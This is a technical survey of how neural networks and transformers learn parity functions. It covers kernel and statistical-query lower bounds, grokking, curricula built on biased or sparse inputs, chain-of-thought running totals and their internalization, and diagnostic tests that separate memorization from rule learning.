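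In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), Yoshua Bengio, Olivier Delalleau and Nicolas Le Roux studied predictors that place a positive or negative Gaussian bump on each stored input. To classify a new input, such a predictor adds the values of all the bumps at that input and a constant, then outputs the sign of the total. They proved that it can match the parity of all n bits only if it has bumps on at least half of all possible inputs, which is about 537 million for n = 30.

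A short calculation shows why. Suppose that all bumps have the same width and shrink by a factor ρ for each bit of distance, and let f(y) be the predictor's total at input y. Solving for the heights of the bumps shows that the height at x is proportional to the sum, over all inputs y, of

(−ρ)^d · (f(y) − b)

where d is the number of bits in which x and y differ. If f has the sign of the parity everywhere, each additional differing bit reverses the sign of both (−ρ)^d and f(y). The products of these two factors therefore all have the same sign and cannot cancel. The constant b can offset them only for inputs with one of the two labels, so every input with the other label needs a bump.

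Sparse parities vary less, but methods that use a fixed measure of similarity between inputs still need many examples to learn them. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) note in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that any such method needs on the order of n^k examples to predict a k-sparse parity with low squared error. These methods include networks whose weights barely move from their starting values, however wide they are and however long they train.

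Gaussian elimination recovers the rule from the stored examples. At n = 30, the first 32 or so of 1,000 random examples usually span the input space. Any input is then the sum modulo 2 of about 15 stored inputs, and its label is the sum modulo 2 of their labels, even if none of them resembles it.

### Data, width, time and luck

Gradient training on a fixed set can also find the rule when k is small. Edelman and colleagues adapted the statistical query bound to this case. Take a network with p weights and train it for T steps on m examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if

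p · T · m ≤ δ · C(n,k) / 2

then for at least one k-sparse parity, training fails to pick up any information about the labels with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the errors in the gradients are as unhelpful as a sample of m examples allows. A larger network, a longer run or more data can each make up for a shortage of the others. So can luck, because a lower success probability δ requires a smaller product.

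The bound is far too weak to predict when ordinary training succeeds. For example, when n = 100 and a network with 100,000 weights trains for 100,000 steps on 1,000 examples, the product of weights, steps and examples is 10¹³. The bound then rules out a 50% success rate only when k is about 11 or more.

They also proved that some of these trades between width and sample size work. In their construction, each hidden unit starts with weight 1 on s random input positions and 0 on the rest. Those s positions include all of S with probability about (s/n)^k, and a unit for which they do needs only about s^(k−1) examples, instead of n^(k−1), to separate the relevant positions from the others. For fixed even k, a width of order (n/s)^k and a sample of order s^(k−1)·n² log n are enough. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width does not depend on n, but the sample grows as n^(k+1) log n. If s is constant,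 the sample grows only as n² log n, but the width grows as n^k.

The experiments comprised about 200,000 training runs of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. Across the runs, n ranged from 50 to 300, k was 3 or 4, the training set had 100 to a million examples, and the hidden layer had 10 to 100,000 units. Every run used SGD with batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01, for at most 100,000 steps. A run succeeded if its error on 10,000 held-out inputs fell to 10% or less. The conference version, *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, gives the success rate over 50 runs for each combination of settings. The table shows some of these rates for k = 3 and standard starting weights.

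| Width | n = 50, m = 1,000 | n = 100, m = 3,000 | n = 200, m = 20,000 | n = 200, m = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 2% | 72% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 26% | 100% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 56% | 100% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Wider networks needed fewer examples throughout the grid. At n = 100, the widest networks nearly always succeeded with 3,000 examples, while networks of 10 units needed 10,000 to succeed about half the time. The widest networks had more than ten million weights, enough to memorize 3,000 labels, yet the extra capacity helped them find the rule. They still used far more data than elimination, which needs about 120 examples at n = 100, or trying every set of three positions, which needs about 38.

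Edelman and colleagues attribute the benefit of width to a parallel search, in which more units give more chances of a lucky start. They tested this with a network of 100 units on parities with n = 50 and k = 5, using fresh examples. After training, they kept the five units with the largest weights, reset them to their starting values and trained them alone. These five learned quickly with new random batches, while most networks of five newly drawn units did not.

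Starting each unit with only two nonzero weights made training much more reliable on long inputs. At n = 300 and k = 4, training from standard starting weights succeeded in at most 2% of runs at any width and sample size. With the sparse start and 30,000 examples, every run with at least 3,000 units succeeded.

The last two columns of the table show that adding data can hurt. At n = 200 and a width of 1,000, every run succeeded with 20,000 examples and none with 100,000, yet 68% succeeded when every batch was new. Edelman and colleagues do not explain this, but report that the sample sizes at which it happens depend on the weight decay. After a failed run, other weight decay and width settings are therefore worth trying before concluding that the data set is too small.

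### Grokking

When the training set is barely large enough to learn the rule from, successful runs take much longer. In many of them, the network first fits the training set while its accuracy on new inputs stays near chance. Much later, that accuracy jumps to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) examined what changes inside the network during the jump. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on 1,000 examples with n = 40 and k = 3, and repeated the run five times. To count the units that matter, they removed as many as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights.

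Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. At the jump, the number of units they depended on fell to six in three of the runs and eight in the other two. The weights of these units were about as large as those of the rest until shortly before the jump, when they began to grow rapidly. The weights of most of the other units shrank toward zero. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training set and a sparse one that computes the parity.

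The number of units suggests how the sparse subnetwork may work. Eight units can compute a 3-bit parity if each handles one of the eight patterns of the relevant bits, and the paper also constructs a version with six. Four units would be enough, but no run reached that solution. The link to these constructions is a guess from the unit counts, since the paper does not compare them with the trained weights.

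Even before test accuracy jumps, the training examples rule out every parity except the correct one. With 1,000 examples and n = 40, Gaussian elimination could have found the rule from the first 60. But a network can also represent many functions that are not parities and fit the same labels. During grokking, the network changes from computing one of these functions to computing the parity.

### Why some runs show no delay

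*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, March 2026) reported no grokking in 15 runs on sparse parity. At n = 20 and n = 30, accuracy on new inputs rose together with training accuracy. At n = 40, it rose an average of 120 steps before training accuracy did. All the networks learned the rule without a stage of pure memorization.

| | Merrill and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
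|---|---|---|
| n | 40 | 20, 30 and 40 |
| k | 3 | 3 |
| Training data | 1,000 examples | "Abundant" |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Runs | 5 | 15, five for each n |
| Delay | Long | None |

AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Each step shrinks a weight by the learning rate times the decay, which is nominally 0.1% in both cases despite the very different weight decay settings. Merrill and colleagues also saw grokking with a tenth of that decay, so the strength of the decay alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

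The optimizer may contribute. AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight, so small gradients can still produce sizable updates. On a different task, addition modulo 97, Truong and colleagues found that AdamW showed grokking, while SGD with the same learning rate and weight decay shrank all the weights to almost zero and never fitted the training set. That result does not carry over to the parity runs of Merrill and colleagues, which used SGD with 100 times the learning rate and one-hundredth the weight decay.

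Their theory attributes grokking to the size of the weights. A network first reaches a memorizing solution with large weights, and weight decay then slowly shrinks them until the network reaches a smaller solution that follows the rule. If V is the sum of the squared weights, the delay is proportional to

log(V at memorization / V after grokking) / (learning rate × weight decay)

In the parity runs, V instead grew by 64% to 97% after the network had fitted the training set. By the time these networks fitted the training set, they already predicted new inputs well. Truong and colleagues count this lack of delay as a correct prediction, but it is weak support because they never measured a memorizing solution whose weights could be compared with those of the rule.

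The amount of data is the most likely explanation. Truong and colleagues write that with abundant data the network finds the sparse parity directly. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews work by Tanishq Kumar and co-authors that found grokking, the delay between fitting the training set and learning the rule, only at intermediate sample sizes. The training set must be small enough for the network to fit it without the rule, but large enough for the network to find the rule eventually. Kumar and co-authors also produced grokking without weight decay, so shrinking weights cannot be its only cause.

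The large grid of runs supports this explanation, because it used the same batch size, learning rate and main weight decay setting as Merrill and colleagues, and the delay appeared where there was barely enough data. Training both optimizers on the same 1,000 examples would show how much the optimizer contributes.

### Shortening the wait

Changing the update rule can remove most of the delay. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) argue in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* that training stalls because the gradient is much larger in some directions than in others. The network moves quickly in the directions where the gradient is large, which may be enough to fit the training set, and slowly in the directions that lead to the rule.

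One method uses singular value decomposition to write the hidden layer's gradient matrix as a sum of independent directions, each multiplied by a size. It then sets all the nonzero sizes to 1 and leaves the directions unchanged. In a simplified linear model with one strong feature and one weak feature of variance ε, ordinary gradient descent from large starting weights needs about 1/ε steps to predict new inputs well. With equal sizes, the number of steps no longer depends on ε.

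Ordinary SGD went through a long plateau on parities with (n, k) = (400, 2), (100, 3) and (50, 4), while the new method usually reached high test accuracy within a few passes over the data. The decomposition adds computation to each step, though an approximate version also works. The method speeds up training on sparse parities, but the lower bounds for dense ones still apply because rescaling a gradient adds no information about the secret.

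### Testing a trained model

These five tests distinguish memorised examples from a learned rule and show whether a failure comes from the data or the training. They assume uniform inputs and, unless stated otherwise, correct labels.

1. **Measure accuracy on new inputs.** Remove any input that also appears in the training set. This matters when n is small. At n = 10, for example, 1,000 random examples cover about 62% of all inputs, so a lookup table would score 81% on a random test set. Use enough test inputs as well, since the standard error of a 50% score is 5 percentage points with 100 inputs and 0.5 with 10,000.
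2. **Compare the number of examples with what the rule requires.** Run elimination on the training inputs to find their rank r. If k is known, also compute log₂ C(n,k), the minimum number of examples for reliable recovery.
3. **Test inputs inside and outside the span separately.** This applies only when r is below n. Random inputs rarely fall inside the span when r is much smaller than n, so make some by adding random groups of training inputs modulo 2. Adding their labels gives the correct label for each new input.
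4. **Flip single bits.** For each position, take a few hundred new inputs, flip that bit and record how often the model's output changes. This test needs no labels.
5. **Retrain on random labels.** Keep the inputs and all the settings, replace the labels with coin tosses, and compare how quickly the network fits them.

Adding training examples together modulo 2 is also useful when r = n and there is no held-out test data. If one picks each of n linearly independent training inputs with probability 1/2 and adds the chosen ones, the result is a uniformly random input with a known label. With noisy labels, it is better to add only two examples. At η = 0.1, the sum of their labels is wrong 18% of the time, so a model that has learned the rule perfectly will score about 82% on these sums.

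| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Nearly 100% on new inputs | The model has learned the rule for this input distribution |
| Nearly 0% on new inputs | The model computes the parity with its output flipped, often because of a sign convention |
| About 50%, with r = n | The data determine the rule, but training has not found it |
| About 50%, with r < n and no limit on k | The data leave several rules possible, so collect more examples |
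| About 50%, with m < log₂ C(n,k) | No method can reliably recover the rule, even if k is known |
| About 50%, with r < n but m well above log₂ C(n,k) | A search over sets of k positions can find the rule, but plain elimination cannot |
| Right inside the span, about 50% outside | The model has learned everything that the examples determine without further assumptions |
| Right inside the span and outside | The model also favors the right candidate, perhaps because it has few relevant bits |
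| Flipping some bits always changes the output, and flipping others never does | The model computes the parity of the first group, or its negative |
| Flipping almost any bit changes the output some of the time | The model has not isolated a set of relevant positions |
| Random labels take about as long to fit as real ones | High training accuracy is no evidence of a rule |
| Random labels take much longer, or the network cannot fit them | The network uses some structure in the real labels, so check the other tests to see whether it is the parity |

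If r = n − 1, two parities fit the data. A model that has learned the wrong one scores 100% on inputs inside the span and 0% on inputs outside it. Half of uniformly random inputs fall outside the span, so the model scores about 50% on a uniform test set, the same as a model that has learned nothing.

The bit-flipping test also works for imperfect models. If a model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, flipping a bit in S changes its output on at least 1 − 2ε of inputs, and flipping any other bit changes it on at most 2ε. At 95% accuracy, these limits are 90% and 10%, so the two groups are easy to separate. The set of bits identified by the test can then be checked against the m training labels. A wrong set that was not chosen to fit these labels matches all of them with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

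A network trained by Abbe and Sandon shows how to combine the tests. They trained it on 1,000 random images of 169 squares each, and its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. That many random images almost certainly have full rank, so the data determined the parity, but the network had only memorized its training set.

When k is small, a test accuracy of 50% may only mean that training has not run long enough. The number of units that affect the predictions can help decide whether to continue. Merrill and colleagues computed this number from the training data alone and found that it fell sharply as test accuracy rose. For dense parities, the lower bounds give little reason to keep training, and Gaussian elimination on the same data is the better choice.

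A network can also memorize some labels and learn a rule at the same time. Leon describes experiments by Xu and co-authors on four clusters of points labeled by exclusive-or, with some of the training labels flipped. The network fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and later reached nearly optimal accuracy on new points while still fitting the wrong labels. With noisy parity data, a network that reaches 100% training accuracy must have memorized the wrong labels, but only testing it on new inputs can show whether it has learned the parity too.

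## Changing the examples or the supervision so that training works

Gradient training fails on dense parities when the inputs are uniform and each example has only a final label. It can succeed if the inputs make single bits correlate with the label, or if the labels include intermediate results. Either change gives the learner information about the secret that it cannot get by averaging over ordinary examples.

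### Biased inputs

Suppose the bits are still independent, but each is 1 with probability below one half. Written as signs, every xᵢ then has the same positive average μ. A product of independent signs averages the product of their averages, so the label averages μ^k. If position i belongs to S, multiplying the label by xᵢ removes one factor, and the product averages μ^(k−1). If i lies outside S, the multiplication adds a factor, and the average is μ^(k+1). The gap between the two cases is

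μ^(k−1) · (1 − μ²)

When k is at least 2, this gap is 0 for uniform inputs, but it is positive for every μ between 0 and 1. The gradient contains the same averages. If a hidden unit is active on every input, its ith weight changes in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ, so the weights on S grow faster than the others.

The gap is large only if ones are rare. If k = 20 and 40% of the bits are ones, the hidden positions contain eight ones on average, and the number of ones is about equally likely to be odd or even whether bit i is 0 or 1. If only 2.5% of the bits are ones, the other 19 hidden positions are usually all 0, so changing bit i from 0 to 1 usually changes the label from 0 to 1.

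| Share of ones (k = 20) | Gap | Examples at which sampling error equals the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 40% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 25% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 370 billion |
| 10% | 0.0052 | 13,400 |
| 2.5% | 0.037 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.0038 | 1,000 |

The best share of ones is close to 1/(2k), which is 2.5% here. Separating the 20 relevant bits from the 80 others with 99% confidence then takes about 5,000 examples, 50 times the number in the last column. Gaussian elimination needs only about 370 examples with this share of ones, but measuring correlations also works when some labels are wrong. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, point out that with a fixed bias the complexity of this method is linear in n and exponential in k. With a share of ones near 1/k, it is also polynomial in k.

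### Inputs that depend on the secret

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proved that gradient descent succeeds with a different change to the inputs. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the bits in S are all +1 or all −1 with equal probability, and the remaining bits are uniform. Daniely and Malach take k to be odd, so in this second half the label equals each bit in S. Over the whole distribution, each bit in S therefore has correlation 1/2 with the label, and every other bit has correlation 0.

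In some hidden units, the first gradient step makes the weights on S large and leaves the other weights close to 0. The remaining steps mainly adjust how the network combines those units. For a fixed error, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the proof uses on the order of k¹⁶ hidden units and k¹⁰ steps. It also requires n to be at least on the order of k³⁴, which is about 5 × 10²⁸ for k = 7, ignoring constant factors.

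The result still separates networks from linear methods, because a linear predictor on a fixed set of features cannot do well on all these distributions unless the number of features or the size of its weights is exponential in k. But whoever generates the inputs must already know S, and anyone else could find S by checking which bits correlate with the label.

### From biased inputs to uniform ones

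Using independent biased bits doesn't require knowing S, only a way to get labels for inputs with few ones. But with n = 100 and 2.5% ones, a biased input typically contains two or three ones, while a uniform input contains about 50. A network can fit the biased inputs perfectly and still predict uniform inputs no better than chance.

Cornacchia and Mossel therefore used curriculum learning, which presents easier examples before harder ones, training first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. They used a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units on parities with n = 100 and k = 20. When 2.5% of the input bits in the first stage were ones, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at one half throughout the first stage, then fell quickly to zero in the second. Without the first stage, the network had learned nothing measurable after 25,000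 epochs.

A second experiment, with k = 10, varied the bias. Training took more than 100,000 steps both when the inputs were close to uniform and when only one bit in a thousand differed from the rest.

They proved two versions of the result for even k, with specially chosen starting weights and learning rates. In both, one large biased batch trains the hidden layer, and uniform inputs then train the output layer. With the hinge loss, the total computation is about n¹⁹, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the error. With a loss that subtracts the average label and the average output before multiplying them, it is about n³k⁸. For n = 100 and k = 20, that is 10³⁸ operations with the first loss and 3 × 10¹⁶ with the second, while Gaussian elimination takes a few million. Subtracting the averages helps because it removes the μ^(k+1) term that the gradients of all the weights share.

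The proofs still hold when the gradients have only polynomial precision, so the gain comes from the inputs. This differs from the networks built to run elimination, which have to store individual examples.

The second stage succeeds only if the same rule holds for both kinds of input. Cornacchia and Mossel also studied rules that use one hidden set when the input has few ones and a different set when it has many. They showed that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, noisy gradient descent on ordinary fully connected networks of polynomial size fails to learn some rule of this type.

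### Sorting a data set that already contains sparse inputs

Most people with parity data cannot get labels for new inputs of their choice. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) asked whether presenting a fixed data set in a particular order can help. A small fraction ρ of their inputs have few ones, and the rest are uniformly random. The curriculum starts with the inputs that have few ones, then uses the whole data set. Sorting only requires counting the ones in each input, which took under a second on average for ten million 100-bit inputs.

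For fixed k, they proved that a ReLU network with k + 1 hidden units, and so about n weights, learns in about n steps with this ordering. Without the ordering, if k is at least 6 and ρ is below about n⁻⁴, any fully connected network with about n weights needs about n² steps of noisy gradient descent. At n = 100, this means that fewer than about one input in 100 million is sparse, and the lower bound also assumes batches of at least about 10¹⁶ examples. The theorem shows that order alone can matter, but it does not cover data sets of practical size.

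The experiments used a network with four hidden layers to learn 5-bit parities with n = 100, where the sparse inputs had 1% ones. Training on the sparse inputs first helped most when they made up 1% of the data set. As sparse inputs became rarer, training in random order came to need a million examples, the same as with uniform inputs alone. With the sparse inputs first, 100,000 examples were enough for every parity size tested. When half the inputs were sparse, this ordering slowed training.

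These sparse inputs contain one 1 on average, and an input whose only 1 is at position i has the label sᵢ. Among 100,000 examples, about 1,000 are sparse and about 370 of those have exactly one 1, so most of the secret can be read directly from the labels without any training. Uniform inputs are almost never this sparse. At n = 100, only about one in 3.5 million has 25 or fewer ones. If the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination can still produce inputs with a single 1 by adding uniform examples modulo 2.

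### Running totals

The other approach keeps the inputs uniform and adds labels for intermediate results. List the members of S as i₁, i₂, …, i_k and let z_t be the sum modulo 2 of the first t hidden bits. Then

z_t = z_(t−1) + x_(i_t) (mod 2)

and z_k is the label. If the model can see the previous total while it predicts the next one, each step is a parity of two visible values. With n = 30 and k = 16, there are 145 million possible sets S. In a chain of 15 two-bit sums, each sum has fewer than a thousand possible pairs.

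Running totals let a learner find the members of S one at a time. Adding z_(t−1) to z_t gives the bit at position i_t, so the learner can look for the input column that matches this sum in every example. For n = 100 and k = 50, it can identify all 50 positions from 33 examples with a failure probability below one in a million. For k = 90, 34 examples are enough. Elimination needs 120 because it gets one label from each example instead of k.

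This works only if every chain lists the positions in the same order. If the order changes at random between examples, the sums of successive totals give the bits in S in scrambled order, so the learner can tell only how many of them are 1. That number correlates with every bit in S, but its random variation grows as √k. A learner that measures these correlations therefore needs a number of examples proportional to k. For n = 100 and 99% confidence, it needs about 2,800 examples for k = 50 and 5,000 for k = 90.

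Inconsistent chains can hinder learning more for other kinds of rules. Joshi, Magen and colleagues studied rules that apply a weighted vote repeatedly and feed each result back in as input (*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, 2026). Chains from one source make these rules easy to learn. When the chains come from two sources, learning can be as hard as breaking standard cryptography, even if every chain is correct, provided it is hard to predict from the input which source wrote the chain. Their proof does not apply to parities, and they give a noisy parity example in which mixed chains still reveal enough to learn the rule.

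### Why the chain gives gradient training a signal

A transformer's attention layers compute, at each position in a sequence, a weighted average of values at earlier positions, and training adjusts the weights. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parities efficiently from chains of intermediate results. They also proved that, for k proportional to n, training on final labels alone can fail when the errors in the gradients shrink only polynomially with n.

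*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* uses the same setting and shows where the signal comes from. The intermediate results form a tree. With bits written as ±1, the lowest nodes are products of pairs of hidden bits, each higher node is the product of two nodes below it, and the root is the label. To compute a node, attention should put half its weight on each of the two values below it. It then outputs their average, which is ±1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, and a fixed function maps that average to their product.

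At the start of training, attention spreads evenly over about n values, so the squared average contains the correct pair with a coefficient of order 1/n². The gradient therefore favors the two correct values by about 1/n², whatever the size of S. A batch of slightly more than n² examples is enough to detect this difference. With only final labels, the corresponding signal for a dense parity is exponentially small.

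Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper bound on test error for parity that grows linearly with the input length when the model writes a chain of thought and exponentially when it doesn't. The bound assumes an idealized learner that finds solutions with small weights and a flat loss around them. Because it is an upper bound, the exponential growth does not prove that learning without a chain must fail.

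### Learning with written steps and answering without them

A model trained this way has to write out roughly k intermediate results before it can answer. Two papers from 2026 prove that further training can remove them.

The first of these, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, deletes one level of the tree at a time. The model starts with all intermediate results visible. Each later stage replaces the lowest remaining level with zeros, and the next layer of the transformer learns to use results that the layers below it now compute internally. This takes log₂ k stages, each with one gradient step on a new batch of slightly more than n² examples. In an experiment with n = 30 and k = 16, the loss rose briefly at the start of each stage and fell back to near zero. After four stages the model reached 100% accuracy from the input bits alone.

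The model's design helps considerably. Fixed gates activate each layer only at the positions for its own level of the tree, and a mask hides values from the same and higher levels. These choices depend on n and k but not on S, so the model still has to learn S from the intermediate labels, but not how to organize the computation.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) remove running totals one at a time from a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. Its output depends on a weighted sum of the input bits through a fixed function that is 0 at even integers and 1 at odd ones. In phase t, the model must predict the running total z_t directly from the input. It already computes z_(t−1), so it needs to add only one position. With batches of order n³ (ignoring logarithmic factors) and about n steps per phase, the final model is correct on every input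 with high probability.

They also tested ordinary ReLU networks with n = 25, k = 12 and 10% of the final labels wrong. The network received the first 11 running totals as extra inputs, and the curriculum replaced them with zeros one by one. It learned to predict the parity without them, while a network that never received them failed. Training on examples from all the stages mixed in random order also worked, so the order was not essential in this case. At this size, guessing an error-free set of 25 examples takes about 14 attempts, so the failure without the running totals reflects a limit of the training method.

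Removing the steps can make a model less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to count modulo small numbers, the models trained to skip the steps often matched the step-writing models on new inputs from the training distribution, but failed more often on inputs with unusual sums. For counting modulo 2, which is the parity of all the bits, deeper networks did better on the unusual inputs. Their theorem avoids this problem because its model has the odd-or-even function built in. A model with internalized steps therefore needs testing on biased inputs as well as uniform ones.

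Training a model with a chain of intermediate steps does not by itself teach it to answer without one. In *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026), He, Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply sequences of elements from 60-element groups. Every input matters in this task, so the model does not have to find a hidden subset of relevant inputs. Models that wrote out every running product were always right, even on sequences of 128 elements. When they replaced the running products with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, which is chance.

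This collapse happened even for addition modulo 60, the task closest to parity. Other models learned that task without writing a chain, by training to predict the running product at every position. A single pass can therefore do the computation, and the collapse came from how the first models were trained. For the even permutations of five objects, where the order of multiplication matters, models without a chain failed once sequences grew too long for their number of layers. A two-layer model failed at 16 elements and a four-layer model at 64.

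Parity is on the easier side of this divide because counting the ones is enough to compute it. According to He and colleagues, a transformer of fixed depth can count them in one pass if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. At fixed precision, its accuracy on the parity of all the bits approaches 50% as inputs get longer.

### Revealing part of a solution

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards for its own attempts. If a solution has many steps and only a fully correct one earns a reward, a model early in training almost never receives any. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the model the first part of a worked solution and rewards it for completing the rest. The method reveals less of that solution next time if the model's average reward on the problem reaches a threshold, and more if the reward is too low.

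The test task is a chain of small parities. For each of 16 input bits xᵢ, the model writes a free bit yᵢ and then a running total, defined by

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ + xᵢ (mod 2)

A model that writes totals at random gets all 16 right about once in 65,536 attempts. If the method reveals every step except the last, the chance rises to one half. The free bit also helps, because changing it reverses the correct total. Once the model learns this, it has only two other relevant values to find. When the model gets the last step right, training moves to the last two steps, and so on back to the beginning.

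With 1,024 worked examples, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model learned the task in under 700 iterations. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at a reward of 0.1, which is the reward for correctly formatted output. An earlier method, which cut the solutions at fixed points instead of adapting the cuts to the model, reached 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

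Each step here depends on three values, so the result concerns long chains of sparse parities and does not show that a model can find one large hidden set. The method also needs a complete solution for every training problem. On mathematics problems, it did not help models already tuned to follow instructions or models whose earlier training had covered most of the problem types.

### When only final answers are available

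The methods differ in what a trainer must have and in what they reveal about S:

| Change | What the trainer needs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal hidden bits in half the inputs | Knowledge of S | Each relevant bit has correlation 1/2 with the label |
| Biased bits | Labels for inputs with few ones | Relevant bits correlate more strongly with the label |
| Sparse inputs first | A data set that contains some | The same, without new labels |
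| Running totals in a fixed order | Knowledge of S | The members of S, one at a time |
| Running totals in random orders | Knowledge of S | The number of ones in S for each input |
| Partial solutions | Complete solutions to the training problems | The later steps, one at a time |

None of this information is available when the inputs are uniform and the training data contains only final answers, and letting the model write its own steps does not supply it. If a model computes correct running totals for a set with one wrong position, its final answer is still right only half the time, so rewarding the final answer cannot favor chains of steps that are nearly correct.

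All these methods change a network's weights until the network itself computes the parity. A language model that can run code can instead take slightly more than n correctly labeled examples, write a short program for Gaussian elimination, and read the secret from the output. Its weights stay the same, so the limits on gradient training do not apply, but noisy labels hinder it as much as they hinder any other program. Its success is not evidence about whether gradient training on the same examples would find the rule.
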